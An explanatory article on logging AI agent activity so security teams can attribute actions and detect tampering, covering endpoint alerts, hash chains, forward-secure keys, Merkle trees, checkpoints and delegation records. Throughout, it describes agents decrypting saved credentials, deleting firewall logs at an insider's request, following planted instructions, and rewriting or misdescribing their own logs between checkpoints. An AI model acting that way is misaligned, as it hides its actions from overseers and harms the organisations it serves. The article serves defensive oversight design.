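# Tamper-resistant, attributable logs of AI agent activity, and how security teams tell agents from intruders

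## What agent logs and security operations centres are, and why agents strain both

An AI agent is a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, that runs in a loop with tools to act on computers and services without a person approving each step. An agent log is an ordered record of what the agent did, with one entry per event. Organisations keep these logs to find faults and in case someone later asks who deleted a file or copied a password. The security operations centre (SOC), the team that watches an organisation's systems for attacks, investigates alerts and responds, usually has to answer that question. Agents make the team's work harder because an agent doing an ordinary task can leave traces that look like a break-in, and because some agents have broken into systems.

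### How an agent acts, and where its actions leave a trace

The model on its own only turns text into text. It can produce a request to use a tool, but other software has to carry out the request, as Hugging Face explains in *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026). That software is the harness. It calls the model, passes on its requests, returns the results and decides when to stop. A tool call is one such request in a structured format, such as a request to run a command, read a file or fetch a page. Usage varies, and some vendors call everything except the model a harness. The narrower sense is more useful for logging because every tool call passes through the harness, which can record it. The harness can't necessarily record what a command does once it has started, because a script can launch further programs that the harness never handles.

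The harness is one of several places where an agent's activity can be recorded. The operating system can record processes and files, network equipment can record connections, and the service the agent contacts usually keeps its own log. The model can also generate an account of what it did, which is the easiest record to get but also the weakest.

*Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026), a study of unapproved agents on company machines, defines an agent as any software that connects to a language model, turns the model's output into actions in a loop and has tools to act with. This definition covers a commercial coding assistant and also a home-made script of a few dozen lines, which has no installer and may not appear in any inventory.

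### What a SOC works with

A SOC gets much of its information about a laptop from endpoint detection and response (EDR), software on individual machines that records behaviour and alerts on or blocks activity that resembles an attack. EDR records go to a central log store, the security information and event management (SIEM) platform, along with records from servers and firewalls. *Implementing SIEM and SOAR platforms* (2025), from Australia's national cyber security centre (ASD's ACSC), describes a SIEM as a system that collects and centralises log data, then analyses it against rules and a baseline of business as usual.

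When a rule matches, the platform issues an alert, which prompts a person to investigate. An alert is a false positive if no security event or incident is occurring. Staff who receive too many false positives develop what ASD's ACSC calls alert fatigue, and they miss real incidents or respond late. The central store also helps preserve logs, because intruders sometimes alter or delete them to hide their activity, and a protected copy on a different system is harder to reach.

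### Four actions on a developer's laptop

Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to find out why a web page fails after login. The agent runs on her laptop, under her account. It reads a project file that holds the page's settings, then runs a shell command (a typed instruction to the operating system) to start the tests. The tests need a browser that is already logged in, so the agent opens the browser's credential store, which holds encrypted passwords and login data, and decrypts an entry to automate the login. Finally, it sends a web request to the page.

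| Action | What the endpoint log holds | Account in the record | Alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads a project file | The file, the program and the time | The developer | No |
| Runs a shell command | The command and the program that started it | The developer | No |
| Opens the credential store | A script that decrypts browser data | The developer | Yes |
| Sends a web request | A connection to an outside address | The developer | No |

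The case is invented, but its credential-store step is based on a real incident. *When AI agents look like attackers*, by the security vendor Sophos, examines one week of the company's own Windows data from June 2026. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had used an add-on for controlling a browser, which led to a chain of programs ending in a script that decrypted browser data through Windows' own data-protection function. A Sophos rule blocked it. Sophos judged the activity almost certainly benign but considered the block correct, because the rule exists to stop this kind of decryption.

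"False positive" is therefore an awkward label for the developer's alert. The rule correctly detected a program decrypting saved credentials, but it could not show on whose behalf the program was acting.

### Who acted, and can the record be trusted?

An analyst who opens an alert has to determine who acted, and then whether the record showing this can be trusted. The account field is little help with the first question, because it holds the developer's name whether she typed the command, her agent issued it, or an intruder took over her session. Elastic's *13 million tool calls*, which describes how the search and security software company logs its own staff's coding agents, calls agent activity indistinguishable from the developer's in endpoint detection and response (EDR) data.

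The process trees that Sophos published show the agent's program as the parent of the suspicious script, so an analyst can often tell that an agent was running. But some agents run inside a code editor that also has a terminal, and commands the developer types there descend from the same editor program, so the tree may not show which of them ran a command. Security Risk Advisors' *The AI Attribution Problem Nobody in Security Is Talking About* describes a further difficulty with Claude Cowork, an Anthropic desktop agent that runs in a small virtual machine, where the virtual machine's own service may be the process that touches the laptop's files. Process trees also don't record the agent's task, so an agent following the developer's request can produce the same tree as one following instructions an attacker planted in a project file.

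*ADR* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitoring system the team built for agents at Uber. It covers more than 7,200 machines and over 10,000 agent sessions a day. In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to summarise a work ticket, and the agent reads the user's login keys and makes a web request. EDR can record the file access and the connection, but an analyst would need the prompt to see that neither belongs to the task.

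Websites can't reliably identify their visitors either, because a visiting program chooses the name it presents. Help Net Security's *Bots pose as AI agents, AI agents pose as humans* (2026) reports that an online marketplace received 414,210 visits under the name of a popular consumer AI agent during one week in October. All of them were failed sign-in attempts by attackers testing stolen passwords in bulk. In the reverse case, automated traffic appeared on a telecom carrier's site the day after a large platform launched a personal agent. It signed in, read bills and filled shopping carts while presenting itself as an ordinary desktop browser. The traffic was detected after a browser update, because it switched almost entirely to the new version in about 48 hours, while the carrier's customers took about two weeks. The figures come from Cequence, which sells protection against bots, and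 the sites are anonymous, so they are better evidence that names can be false than of how often they are.

A log from the harness would help the analyst. Elastic's collector records the user, machine, agent, session and tool, along with the command or file path, so she could match the credential-store alert to one agent session. But she may not be able to trust those records. Elastic concedes that a developer with administrator rights can remove the collector, and that on a Mac the user's account can write to the log file before it leaves the machine. The agent runs under that same account, so it can write to the file too unless something else confines it. Li and colleagues' system has a related weakness because it collects prompts and tool calls only once an hour, from files that the agent software keeps on the laptop.

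Security Risk Advisors, a consultancy, objects that agent logs come from the thing under investigation, whereas EDR records processes independently of it. That is a good reason to keep the EDR record, but analysts still need the harness record because EDR alone doesn't show them the session or the task.

People often confuse two properties that affect whether a log can be trusted. A log is tamper-evident if someone can detect later changes to it. Hash chains, in which each record contains a fingerprint of the one before, and checkpoints, which are signed fingerprints held by an outsider, serve this purpose. A log is tamper-resistant if those whose activity it records cannot write to it or delete from it. A log can have either property without the other. A hash-chained file on the developer's laptop may reveal an edit but do nothing to prevent it. A remote store without fingerprints may keep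 the agent out while still letting an administrator rewrite entries undetected.

Elastic calls its log tamper-evident across the whole fleet, in the sense that a machine that stays active after its agent records stop is a warning sign. This would catch a developer who removed the collector, but not a change to a single line of the log.

An agent can damage a log without any hostile purpose. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, joint guidance published in May 2026 by six cyber security agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States, including ASD's ACSC, gives an example. An organisation gives an agent wide write access so that it can install software updates. A malicious insider asks it to apply a security patch and also clean up the firewall logs, and the agent does both because its permissions allow it.

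### Attribution is not authorisation

An action is attributable when an investigator can trace it to a particular agent run and to the person or organisation on whose authority it ran. Attribution is separate from authorisation, which concerns whether the action was allowed. In *Auditable Agents*, Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026) distinguish who is permitted to act from who caused an outcome, and they consider the problem of establishing who caused it largely unsolved when one agent hands work to another.

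The developer's alert shows why an analyst has to distinguish attribution from authorization. Suppose she proves that the coding agent opened the credential store during a session the developer started. That attributes the action, but it doesn't establish whether a request to investigate a broken page covers decrypting saved passwords. The laptop's access controls don't establish this either, because they check only whether the developer's account may open the store. The Hacker News (2026), writing about the Sophos data, argues that an agent should not inherit blanket access to credential stores merely because it runs under a trusted user.

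Security teams can also mistake an intruder for a legitimate agent. In another of the agencies' scenarios, an attacker compromises a minor tool that a purchasing agent relies on, and uses the agent's broad rights to change contracts and approve payments. Every action runs under a trusted agent's identity and passes its permission check, so the audit log looks legitimate and attributes the attacker's actions to the agent.

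Deconfliction is what security teams call checking whether suspicious activity comes from their own side or from an intruder. The term comes from military planning, where it means keeping friendly forces out of one another's way. Time to attribution is the time from an action until the team correctly identifies the responsible party.

### Why agents are harder to log than ordinary programs

Server software commonly runs under its own account, so the account name in a log narrows the search, but a coding agent runs under its user's account. Canale and Soulis tested how well behaviour can identify agents without a separate account name. On one Windows workstation, they ran agents and "behavioural twins", which were the same programs connected to a service that is not an AI model. Two rules that looked only at processes and connections flagged every twin as an agent. Their own detector, which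 also checks which remote service a process talks to, flagged no twin and found every agent in most runs. Canale and Soulis acknowledge that twelve artificial agents on one machine are too few to rank detectors, but the failure of the behavioural rules hardly depends on sample size, because a rule that looks only at what programs do cannot separate two that do the same things. Evidence of which service a process contacted is also short-lived. For model providers behind shared network infrastructure, it lasted between one and five minutes, which is often less time than an analyst needs to open the alert.

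Borrowed credentials are a bigger problem when several agents share one key. The service's log then shows that the key was used, but not which agent used it or whether a thief did. ASD's ACSC and its partners discuss shared and long-lived keys under privilege risks. Under accountability risks, they add the difficulties caused by sub-agents, actions that vary from run to run, and the volume of logs.

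A sub-agent is an agent that another agent calls to do part of a task. The caller doesn't need to know how the sub-agent works, which makes software easier to build but events harder to reconstruct. Nian and colleagues describe an agent that delegates to a second agent, which picks a third-party add-on, which calls an outside service that returns sensitive data. The log records the second agent's call, but not that the first agent started the task or that the second chose the add-on during the task. It therefore doesn't show the full delegation chain, from the person who gave the task to the tool that acted. The agencies add that tools may run outside the boundary that the organisation monitors.

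An investigator who doubts the log of an ordinary script can read the script and can often run it again. An agent can't be checked this way, because identical prompts can lead to different actions. The model's output has a random element, and the surrounding text and the state of the machine differ between runs. If the developer repeats her request, the agent may find another way to log in and never touch the credential store. The original record is then the only evidence of what happened, and any gaps in it can't be filled. Varying behaviour also makes it harder to build the baseline of normal activity that a SIEM uses to assess new events.

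Agents also generate a large volume of logs. Elastic logged more than 13 million tool-call events from over 1,100 machines in two months, roughly 200 per machine per day, excluding prompts, file contents and model replies. Including the model's reasoning and working context makes logs much larger, and the agencies describe much of this extra material as repetitive or loosely structured. But omitting the prompt removes the record that would show whether the developer's task called for a login. Elastic also found that agents constantly read the settings files where developers keep passwords and keys, so a search for agents that touched credentials returns a lot of ordinary work.

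### The kinds of evidence

Evidence on these problems varies in kind and quality. Proofs establish which changes to a log someone can detect, given assumptions about who holds the keys and the copies. Specifications set out what a record should contain, but don't show that anyone records it. Experiments test protected logs on a modest scale. Alert data and surveys describe ordinary organisations, mostly through the products and customers of the vendors that publish them. Incident reports are the most direct evidence of what happens in practice, though the company whose agent misbehaved often helps write them. Established SOC practice, much of it older than agents, shows how teams already separate authorised testers from intruders. Laws and official guidance set out what organisations must or should do, but don't show whether those measures work.

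## What cryptography can and cannot prove about a log

Cryptography can show that nobody has changed a log since a given moment, as long as certain keys stayed secret and somebody kept the right copies. It can't show that the log was complete or correct at that moment. Engineers have developed these protections since the 1990s, mostly by fixing weaknesses in earlier ones, and each fix tends to mean trusting a different person or machine instead.

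### Hash chains

Nearly all of these methods use a hash function, which turns data of any length into a short fingerprint. SHA-256, a common choice, produces 32 bytes. The same input always gives the same fingerprint, and a small change to the input gives a completely different one. Designers also assume that nobody can find two inputs with the same fingerprint, or work back from a fingerprint to an unknown input. These assumptions can fail. SHA-1 was a standard choice in the 1990s, but it is now possible to find two inputs with the same SHA-1 fingerprint.

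The coding agent on the developer's laptop left four records: m₁ for reading the project file, m₂ for the shell command, m₃ for opening the credential store and m₄ for the web request. A hash chain computes a fingerprint hᵢ for each record mᵢ:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, mᵢ)

Here H is the hash function and h₀ is a fixed starting value, such as a row of zeros. Since h₂ depends on h₁, h₃ on h₂ and h₄ on h₃, the last fingerprint depends on all four records.

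Suppose someone tries to hide the credential access by rewriting m₃ as the reading of a harmless settings file. The stored h₃ no longer matches the record. If they also replace h₃, the mismatch moves to h₄, which depends on the old h₃. Removing or swapping records in the middle of the log also breaks the later links.

But because the formula contains no secret, anyone who can write to the whole file can change m₃, recompute h₃ and h₄, and leave no broken link. For four records, this takes a tiny fraction of a second. Others can detect the change from the chain only if someone kept the original h₄ where the editor couldn't alter it.

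In *Agent Flight Recorder*, Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) tested a prototype recorder for agent actions by editing and deleting records at ten positions in a log of 10,000. The plain hash chain revealed the tampering at every position except the last record, which has no later link to break. This 90% detection rate overstates the protection a hash chain gives, because it assumes the attacker leaves the later hashes unchanged. An attacker who recomputed them would have escaped detection at all ten positions.

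### Keys that the machine erases

One remedy is a message authentication code (MAC), a fingerprint that nobody can compute or check without a secret key. But if the laptop keeps one key for the whole log, an intruder who takes over the laptop gets the key and can use it to forge past entries.

Forward security limits the damage by changing the key after every record. Mihir Bellare and Bennet Yee set out the idea in 1997 under the name forward integrity, and Schneier and Kelsey (1998), in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, published a full design. In outline, it works like this:

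1. Before logging starts, the laptop and a trusted machine elsewhere share a secret key, k₁.
2. The laptop writes record i with a MAC under key kᵢ.
3. It computes kᵢ₊₁ = H(kᵢ) and erases kᵢ.

The trusted machine still has k₁, so it can compute every later key and check every record. Schneier and Kelsey apply the MAC to the hash chain's current value, so one correct MAC authenticates all the records before it.

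Suppose an intruder takes over the laptop at time t, just after it has written record t and erased that record's key, kₜ. He finds records 1 to t and the next key, kₜ₊₁. He would have to reverse the hash function to get kₜ, so he cannot forge replacements for those records or insert new ones among them. If he arrives before the laptop erases kₜ, record t is exposed too. From record t+1 onwards, he can write anything he likes with a valid MAC. Schneier and Kelsey accept that no security measure can protect entries made after the takeover. Their design also encrypts each record i under a key derived from kᵢ, so he cannot read the earlier records. This is useful for agent logs, which may hold prompts and passwords.

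If an intruder takes over after record 3 and wants to hide the credential access it describes, he can't alter the record, but he can delete it. Records 1 and 2 still have valid MACs, and nothing in them shows that a third record existed. The trusted machine can detect the deletion only if it has other information showing that the log should be longer. Schneier and Kelsey's design provides this by having the laptop register the log at the start and write a closing record at the end. The intruder can't continue the log from record 2 or close it there, because both steps need k₃. The trusted machine therefore finds a log with no closing record, which shows that something is missing but not what.

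No one can draw that conclusion until the laptop next makes contact. Before then, a laptop with a truncated log looks the same as one that its owner has switched off. A count of records stored elsewhere, or a regular "still running" record, shortens the wait, but neither prevents the deletion.

Forward security works less well against agents than against outside intruders. It assumes the machine was uncompromised until time t, but a coding agent runs under the developer's account from the first record. If the recorder also runs under that account and the agent can read its memory, the agent has had access to the keys from the start. The recorder therefore needs its own account or, preferably, its own machine. The laptop must also erase the old keys, and a backup or virtual machine snapshot containing k₁ would defeat the scheme.

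The log collector syslog-ng offers this as an add-on module. Its manual page, *secure-logging*, describes the module as providing forward integrity for system logs.

The scheme still depends on the trusted machine, which holds k₁. Whoever controls that machine can forge every record, and an outsider has to rely on it to check the log. Digital signatures remove this dependence. The signer uses a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature without being able to produce one. *Logcrypt* (Holt and Seamons, 2005) used public-key cryptography to separate creating a log from verifying it. In an email that Travis H. reproduced on a mailing list (*Interesting bit of a quote*, 2006), Kelsey called signatures far more practical than his own earlier method. He added that either method works only if the logging machine writes accurate records in the first place.

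### Merkle trees

Chains are also slow to check when logs are long. To confirm that record 3 belongs to a chain of a million records, an auditor who starts from the final fingerprint has to work through every record after it. *Authenticated Append-only Skip Lists* pointed out that designers had paid little attention to this problem, even though the relevant entry may be years old, with billions of records after it.

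A Merkle tree arranges the hashes in pairs instead of in a line. Certificate Transparency's *Verifiable data structures* illustrates it with four records, which happens to suit the laptop:

- The bottom row holds a₁, a₂, a₃ and a₄, the fingerprints of the four records.
- The next row holds b₁₂ = H(a₁, a₂) and b₃₄ = H(a₃, a₄).
- The top, or root, is r = H(b₁₂, b₃₄).

An auditor who has r from a source she trusts needs only m₃, a₄ and b₁₂ to check the credential record. She hashes m₃ to get a₃, combines it with a₄ to get b₃₄, combines b₁₂ with b₃₄, and compares the result with r. If they match, record 3 is in the log in exactly this form. This check, called a proof of inclusion, doesn't require her to see the other three records.

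Doubling the number of records in the log adds one row to the tree and one hash to the proof. Since 2²⁰ is 1,048,576, a log of 1,000,000 records needs a proof of about 20 hashes, or about 640 bytes at 32 bytes per hash.

In 2009, Crosby and Wallach adapted the tree to a growing log in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, calling the result a history tree. They assumed that nobody trusts the program that keeps the log, so it must prove that individual records are still present and that the current log is consistent with what auditors saw before.

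The auditor can also use the second kind of proof, a proof of consistency, on the laptop's log. Suppose she wrote down the root, b₁₂, when the log had two records. Two records later, the root is r. The logger gives her b₃₄, and she checks that H(b₁₂, b₃₄) equals r. If it does, the first two records are unchanged at the beginning of the longer log. She needs only one extra hash and doesn't have to reread any records. For longer logs, the number of hashes grows as slowly as it does for inclusion proofs.

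A tree contains no secret either, so an operator can alter a record and build a new tree over the result. An operator can also keep two trees, one that includes the record of the credential access and one that omits it, and show them to different auditors. Each tree passes every check when examined alone. Bindschaedler and colleagues call this a fork, and in their tests neither the chain nor the tree detected any of the ten forks they made. Comparison with a root the original recorder had already published detected all ten. A tree offers protection only if auditors request proofs and compare the roots they receive.

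### Checkpoints and who keeps them

Signing the root produces a checkpoint. The signature shows that someone with the private key approved this version of the log. That person could still sign a different version later, so each checkpoint has to go to an outside party, called a witness. The witness requires proof that the new checkpoint is consistent with the last one, and keeps both checkpoints. If the operator later presents a different history, the witness can produce the signed checkpoint that contradicts it.

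The witness needs only fingerprints and signatures, so the organisation can involve an outsider without handing over prompts or customer data. If the records are lost, the fingerprint in a checkpoint still proves that a log existed, but it can't restore any of the contents. Bindschaedler and colleagues list this as a limit of their own system. Somebody also has to keep a copy of the records out of reach of the machine that made them.

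In Schneier and Kelsey's scheme, machines act as witnesses for one another, so no special institution is needed. One machine sends the current value of its hash chain to a second machine, which writes the value into its own log and sends its own value back. To rewrite the first machine's log without leaving a contradiction, an intruder must also rewrite the second's, and that of any other machine with which the first has exchanged values. A company could easily do this across its laptops, but it would be a poor defence against the company's own administrators, who may control all the laptops.

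Transparency logs are a more public version of this arrangement. Their operators publish signed roots of an append-only Merkle tree and provide proofs to anyone who asks. The best-known logs record the certificates that identify websites, and browsers and independent monitors check these logs. An organisation that submits its checkpoints to such a log gets witnesses it didn't choose. Alternatively, it can ask a timestamping authority to sign each fingerprint together with the time.

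Unlike cryptography, write-once storage can prevent deletion. Schneier and Kelsey mention recordable CDs, write-once disks and paper printouts, and cite the astronomer Cliff Stoll, who attached a printer to a networked computer so that an intruder could not erase the log. But this protection comes from the device, and Crosby and Wallach object that the security of commercial "write only" appliances depends on their correct operation, which the customer can't check from the log.

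Blockchain anchoring publishes the root on a public blockchain, a ledger that many independent computers maintain. Bindschaedler and colleagues group records into batches and build a tree over each batch. They publish Rₜ = H(Mₜ, Rₜ₋₁), where Mₜ is the root of batch t and Rₜ₋₁ is the previous published value, so a missing batch leaves a broken link. Only 32 bytes and a pointer to the previous value go on the chain. Anyone can check a log against the published values at any time, without having agreed beforehand on whom to trust. They still need the records and the proof, which someone has to store elsewhere, and they need to know which account on the chain belongs to the recorder.

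| Method | Whom or what one must trust | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Hash chain alone | Everyone who can write to the file | Any of them recomputes the chain |
| Forward-secure MACs | The holder of the first key | The holder forges any record |
| Signed root, no outside copy | The holder of the signing key | The holder signs a second version |
| Outside witness | The witness | The witness colludes or loses its copy |
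| Transparency log | The log's operator, together with those who monitor it | The operator shows different histories to people who never compare them |
| Timestamping authority | The authority | The authority signs a false time |
| Write-once storage | The maker and operator of the storage | The device fails, or its operator replaces it |
| Public blockchain | The computers that maintain the chain | The chain stops or reverses recent entries |

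A simpler option, not in the table, is for the laptop to send each record as it writes it to a machine that everyone trusts, if it has a fast and reliable connection to one. Schneier and Kelsey say that the problem they set out to solve doesn't arise in that case. Many office laptops have such a connection most of the time, and most SOCs already have a central log store. But someone who doubts the store's administrator will still want an outside checkpoint.

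A blockchain seems like more than a SOC needs to find out what its own organisation's agents did. Bindschaedler and colleagues, who built one into their system, say that hash chains with write-once storage suffice for internal audit, and that a transparency log or a timestamping authority may be cheaper and simpler where two parties have agreed on an auditor. They think a public chain is justified in disputes between organisations that never agreed on a neutral party. They haven't tested the alternatives side by side.

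### How much the gap between checkpoints exposes

A checkpoint covers only the records that existed when the recorder made it. Until the next checkpoint, an intruder can rewrite newer records without contradicting any outside copy. The maximum number of unprotected records is the rate of activity multiplied by the time between checkpoints. If an agent takes 10 actions a second and the recorder makes one checkpoint a minute, up to 10 × 60 = 600 records are unprotected.

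Six hundred actions are enough for a break-in. An agent could open the credential store, use what it finds and remove the evidence from the log before the next checkpoint. With one checkpoint per second, it could take only 10 actions between checkpoints.

Average activity is a poor guide to how many records are exposed between checkpoints, because an agent that has gone wrong, or that an intruder is driving, may act faster than average. At Elastic's figure of roughly 200 tool calls per machine per day, which is less than one a minute, a checkpoint every minute would usually leave at most one record exposed, but a burst could leave many more. A checkpoint after a fixed number of records limits the loss in a burst, while one at a fixed interval limits it when little is happening. Using both adds little overhead compared with using one.

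Schneier and Kelsey suggest matching the frequency of contact to how often one expects an intruder to take over the machine. That was reasonable for smart cards and network servers in 1998, but with agents I expect the damage possible per minute to matter at least as much.

Forward-secure MACs close part of the gap. If the laptop erases a key after each of the 600 records, an intruder can't alter the records written before he arrived. He can delete records from the end, but this will show once the laptop fails to continue or close the log correctly. The two methods work well together because the keys guard against rewriting between checkpoints and the checkpoints record how long the log was.

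The gap also grows whenever a checkpoint is not published. A network fault can cause this, or the operator may withhold the checkpoint to avoid committing to a version of the log yet. Bindschaedler and colleagues propose that outsiders monitor whether checkpoints arrive regularly. A late checkpoint is easy to notice, and a SOC could treat it as an alert in its own right.

### A four-level scale, and two questions it leaves out

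Nian and colleagues grade the integrity of an agent's log on four levels:

- **Level 0, none.** Anyone with access can modify entries without detection.
- **Level 1, append-only.** Nobody can delete or reorder entries, but no cryptography binds them together.
- **Level 2, hash-chained.** Each entry depends on the one before, so a change to one invalidates the later links.
- **Level 3, signed.** Digital signatures on entries or batches let a third party check them without relying on the original system.

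The scale is a useful minimum. Only two of the agent-auditing approaches that Nian and colleagues compared had any tamper-evident or cryptographic protection, so most of the field ranks near the bottom of it. The group rates Aegis, a checkpoint for tool calls that some of its members built, at Level 3 because it signs its records and chains them with SHA-256.

That rating follows from the format of the records, so it would be the same if the signing key were in a file on the developer's laptop. If the log were kept there too, the coding agent could read the key, change the credential record, rebuild the chain and sign the result, and a third party who checked the signature would find it valid. A plain log with no hashes or signatures reaches only Level 1, but if the laptop sends it line by line to an append-only store that another team runs, the agent can't change the lines already sent.

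To tell these cases apart, an organisation should ask of any log, whatever its level, who holds the signing key and whether anyone outside has a copy of the log or its checkpoints. If the agent can reach the key and nobody else has a copy, Level 3 offers little more protection against the agent than Level 0, though it still helps against someone who gets hold of the file but not the key.

The levels also mix tamper resistance (Level 1) with tamper evidence (Levels 2 and 3). A signed, hash-chained file can be deleted with one command, which by definition can't happen to a Level 1 log. A higher-level log therefore doesn't necessarily have the protections of the lower levels.

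Signing logs late also limits what the signature can prove. An organisation that discovers an incident may sensibly sign its logs that afternoon to preserve them, but Nian and colleagues note that the signature can only show whether the records changed after signing. If someone altered them that morning, the signature would protect the altered version.

### What no proof covers

Even when a log has separate keys and several witnesses, cryptography cannot prove what happened before a record entered the log or who was using the key.

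Some events never reach the recorder. If the shell command in record 2 starts a program that opens the credential store outside the harness, the harness log will still have three genuine records, a sound chain and a valid checkpoint. Numbering the records doesn't help, because the missing event never got a number. Bindschaedler and colleagues exclude completeness from their aims for this reason. For future work, they suggest running the recorder on hardware that reports a fingerprint of the software it is running, so an outsider could confirm that nobody had altered the gateway for tool calls. That would make the recorder harder to bypass, but the outsider would have to trust the hardware and its keys.

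Cross-references can expose some gaps in a log. In *Audita*, Du and Chen (2026) propose a system for assigning responsibility among cooperating machines, in which every signed message cites the messages it acts on and recipients issue receipts. If someone later deletes a message, the remaining citations and receipts show that it is missing and often who wrote it. Their proofs show that destroying evidence this way produces flagged uncertainty, never a clean acquittal. But a participant influenced through some other channel has nothing to cite, and Du and Chen say that no auditor who relies on the record can see such influence.

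A record can also be false from the start. Suppose the harness logs the model's own description of its action, and the model writes "read a settings file" when it opened the credential store. The hash function works equally well on either text, so the chain will preserve the error. An intruder can exploit this. Schneier and Kelsey describe one who breaks in without leaving a record and, hours later, writes entries for an attack that never happened. Investigators would then have a convincing but wrong time for the break-in, even though the log passes every check.

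True records can mislead as well. Du and Chen construct a case in which insiders with valid keys issue a harmful command only when an innocent participant's message is present, and cite that message as the reason. Every signature is genuine, and the innocent message really was a cause of the harm. Du and Chen's system reports that participant as involved but not culpable, because it broke none of its registered duties. That finding requires a statement of what each participant was supposed to do, which the log's integrity doesn't supply.

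Du and Chen's guarantees assume that nobody steals a signing key, so that investigators can attribute signed actions to the key's owner. They also assume that all influence between participants passes through the recorded channel, and that investigators can rerun the same models exactly. Exact reruns are usually impossible with a commercial model on someone else's servers, so the exact check becomes a statistical one. The theorems remain correct, but they apply to a given incident only to the extent that these assumptions held.

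The assumption about keys is the hardest to defend on a developer's laptop, where an agent works among files that contain credentials. If a thief signs with the agent's key, his actions appear in the log as the agent's. Outside checkpoints from before the theft still protect the older records, as do forward-secure keys. Everything logged after the theft is in doubt, so an investigator needs to know when it happened, but the log may not show this. Because a successful attack may leave no entry, Schneier and Kelsey concede that nobody can be certain from the log that a machine was still uncompromised at a given time. The investigator has to date the theft from records kept outside the thief's control, such as those of the network or the service he used next.

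## What a record must contain to show who acted

A log can pass every cryptographic check and still leave the developer's alert unexplained, because nobody recorded the fact that would explain it. The facts an investigator needs depend on the questions she has to answer, so it makes sense to choose the log's fields by starting from those questions.

### Five conditions for an answer

Nian and colleagues write the result of an audit as a verdict with five parts, V = (s, c, ν, r, σ). These are the action s, the context c in which it happened, the finding ν that it complied with a rule or broke it, the responsible party r, and the guarantee σ that protects the evidence. Each part depends on a different property of the log:

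- **Action recoverability.** The log contains the action in enough detail to reconstruct it. A record of a database query without the query text or the answer fails this condition.
- **Lifecycle coverage.** The log also contains the stages around the action, such as retries, approvals and handovers to other agents.
- **Policy checkability.** A program can decide from the log whether the agent kept to a rule.
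- **Responsibility attribution.** The log contains the full delegation chain behind the action.
- **Evidence integrity.** Nobody can change the log unnoticed, which the four-level scale in the previous section grades.

Nian and colleagues give measures for each condition. For action recoverability, they calculate the share of relevant actions that appear in the log and the share of required fields that each record retains. The endpoint log on the developer's laptop does well on the first measure because it includes all four actions. It does badly on the second because it has no session, task or approval.

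Nian and colleagues use the framework to argue what an audit needs, but they don't show that any organisation has a log this good. They haven't audited any deployed system against all five conditions, and they offer no formal proof that five are enough. They leave each organisation to set its own threshold for each measure and don't suggest values.

### How one missing field defeats a rule

A program that checks a log against a rule can find that the agent complied, that the agent violated the rule, or that the log doesn't allow a decision. Nian and colleagues write the last result as ⊥ and give a condition under which it occurs. Let π be a rule, F the set of fields needed to check it, and S the nonempty set of steps whose records could help decide it. If some field in F is missing from the records of every step in S, then π(L) = ⊥ for the log L.

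They concede that the result isn't deep, and it follows almost directly from what "needed" means. It is still useful because it shows that recording more events of the same kind won't help.

In their example, a company agent reads customer records and then sends an email. The log shows both actions, but not that the agent first tried to send a different email, that a policy check blocked it, or that a person approved the reworded version. An auditor therefore can't tell an ordinary email from one that evaded the block. A rule might let an agent resend a blocked message only with a person's approval. If the log format has no place for approvals, nobody can check whether the rule was followed for any blocked message, however many records the log contains.

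An empty field causes a similar problem. A record with no approval may mean that nobody approved the action or that nobody recorded the approval. Nian and colleagues treat this as an open problem and suggest explicit markers for the start and end of each stage. For a single record, the recorder can take a simpler precaution and write "none requested" when no approval was requested, instead of leaving the field out.

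The proposition covers only rules that a program can check. A program can't check whether a request to investigate a broken page includes decrypting saved passwords, because that is a matter of interpretation. An organisation can use a checkable rule instead, such as requiring prior approval to open any credential store, and make sure its logs record approvals. The proposition also concerns one log at a time. A field missing from the harness log may exist in the ticketing system where somebody clicked "approve".

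### A separate identity for each run

The account field on the laptop holds the developer's name for all four actions. Giving the agent its own identity would fix this. Kühlewind and Birkholz (2026) propose in *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* that each agent hold a credential tied to a cryptographic key that the agent generates and keeps. They also want the credential, which is normally short-lived, to carry a label that distinguishes an AI agent from a person or an ordinary service.

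Many credentials work for anyone who has a copy, but one tied to a key is useless to a thief who copies it without the key. Short-lived credentials also help investigators. If a credential lasts 15 minutes and only one run uses it, an entry in a service's log narrows the suspects to that run and anyone who stole its key in those 15 minutes. If ten agents have shared a key since last year, the suspects are all ten agents and everyone who has had access to any of their machines.

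A record must identify the run as well as the agent. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) requires a session identifier and recommends an agent identifier that survives restarts. A SOC can use the agent identifier to compare an agent's behaviour over several weeks, but it needs the session identifier to separate the run the developer started this morning from the one she started yesterday.

Separate accounts also restrict what an agent can do, which makes them less convenient. Windows normally ties the data it protects to the user's account, so an agent with its own account couldn't have decrypted the developer's saved passwords. She would have had to create a test login for it, which would have taken more work, but there would have been no alert to investigate.

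### Delegation through sub-agents

The record must also identify the person on whose authority the agent acted, which becomes harder as agents call other agents. Kühlewind and Birkholz describe a user who asks an agent for a cheap flight. That agent contacts a booking agency's agent, which contacts an airline's agent, and the user ends up with a business-class ticket that can't be cancelled. Without records of each handover, the user can't tell which of the three agents made the mistake or whom to ask for a refund.

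Suppose the developer's coding agent hands the login to a sub-agent. Kühlewind and Birkholz's scheme then creates a delegation record of who delegated to whom, what the sub-agent may do and until when, and which earlier event led to the handover. The sub-agent receives a narrower permission than its parent, perhaps only to run the login test. When it runs the decryption script, the record lists the chain "developer, coding agent, sub-agent", and nobody along the chain may remove or reorder earlier names. Sharif's draft requires a separate session for each sub-agent that works in parallel. The parent's delegation record must include a pointer to that session, but the draft's list of delegation fields does not name a field for it.

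So far the chain is only a list of names that some program wrote down. A signed delegation token makes the chain harder to fake. An authorisation server issues and signs the token, which states who is acting, for whom, with what permission and until when. In one of Kühlewind and Birkholz's samples, an agent acts for a named user with permission to write to a calendar until 11:00. A service that receives the token can check the signature before acting and log the token with the request. If the agent later puts another user's name in its own log, it has no token to match that entry.

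A delegation token proves that somebody granted a permission. Nian and colleagues object that such tokens cover only the moment of authorisation, not the rest of the run. Tokens also don't help where no program checks them. Windows decrypts a saved password without checking for a delegation token, so on the laptop a token could at most support the record of the web request, and only if the website accepts tokens.

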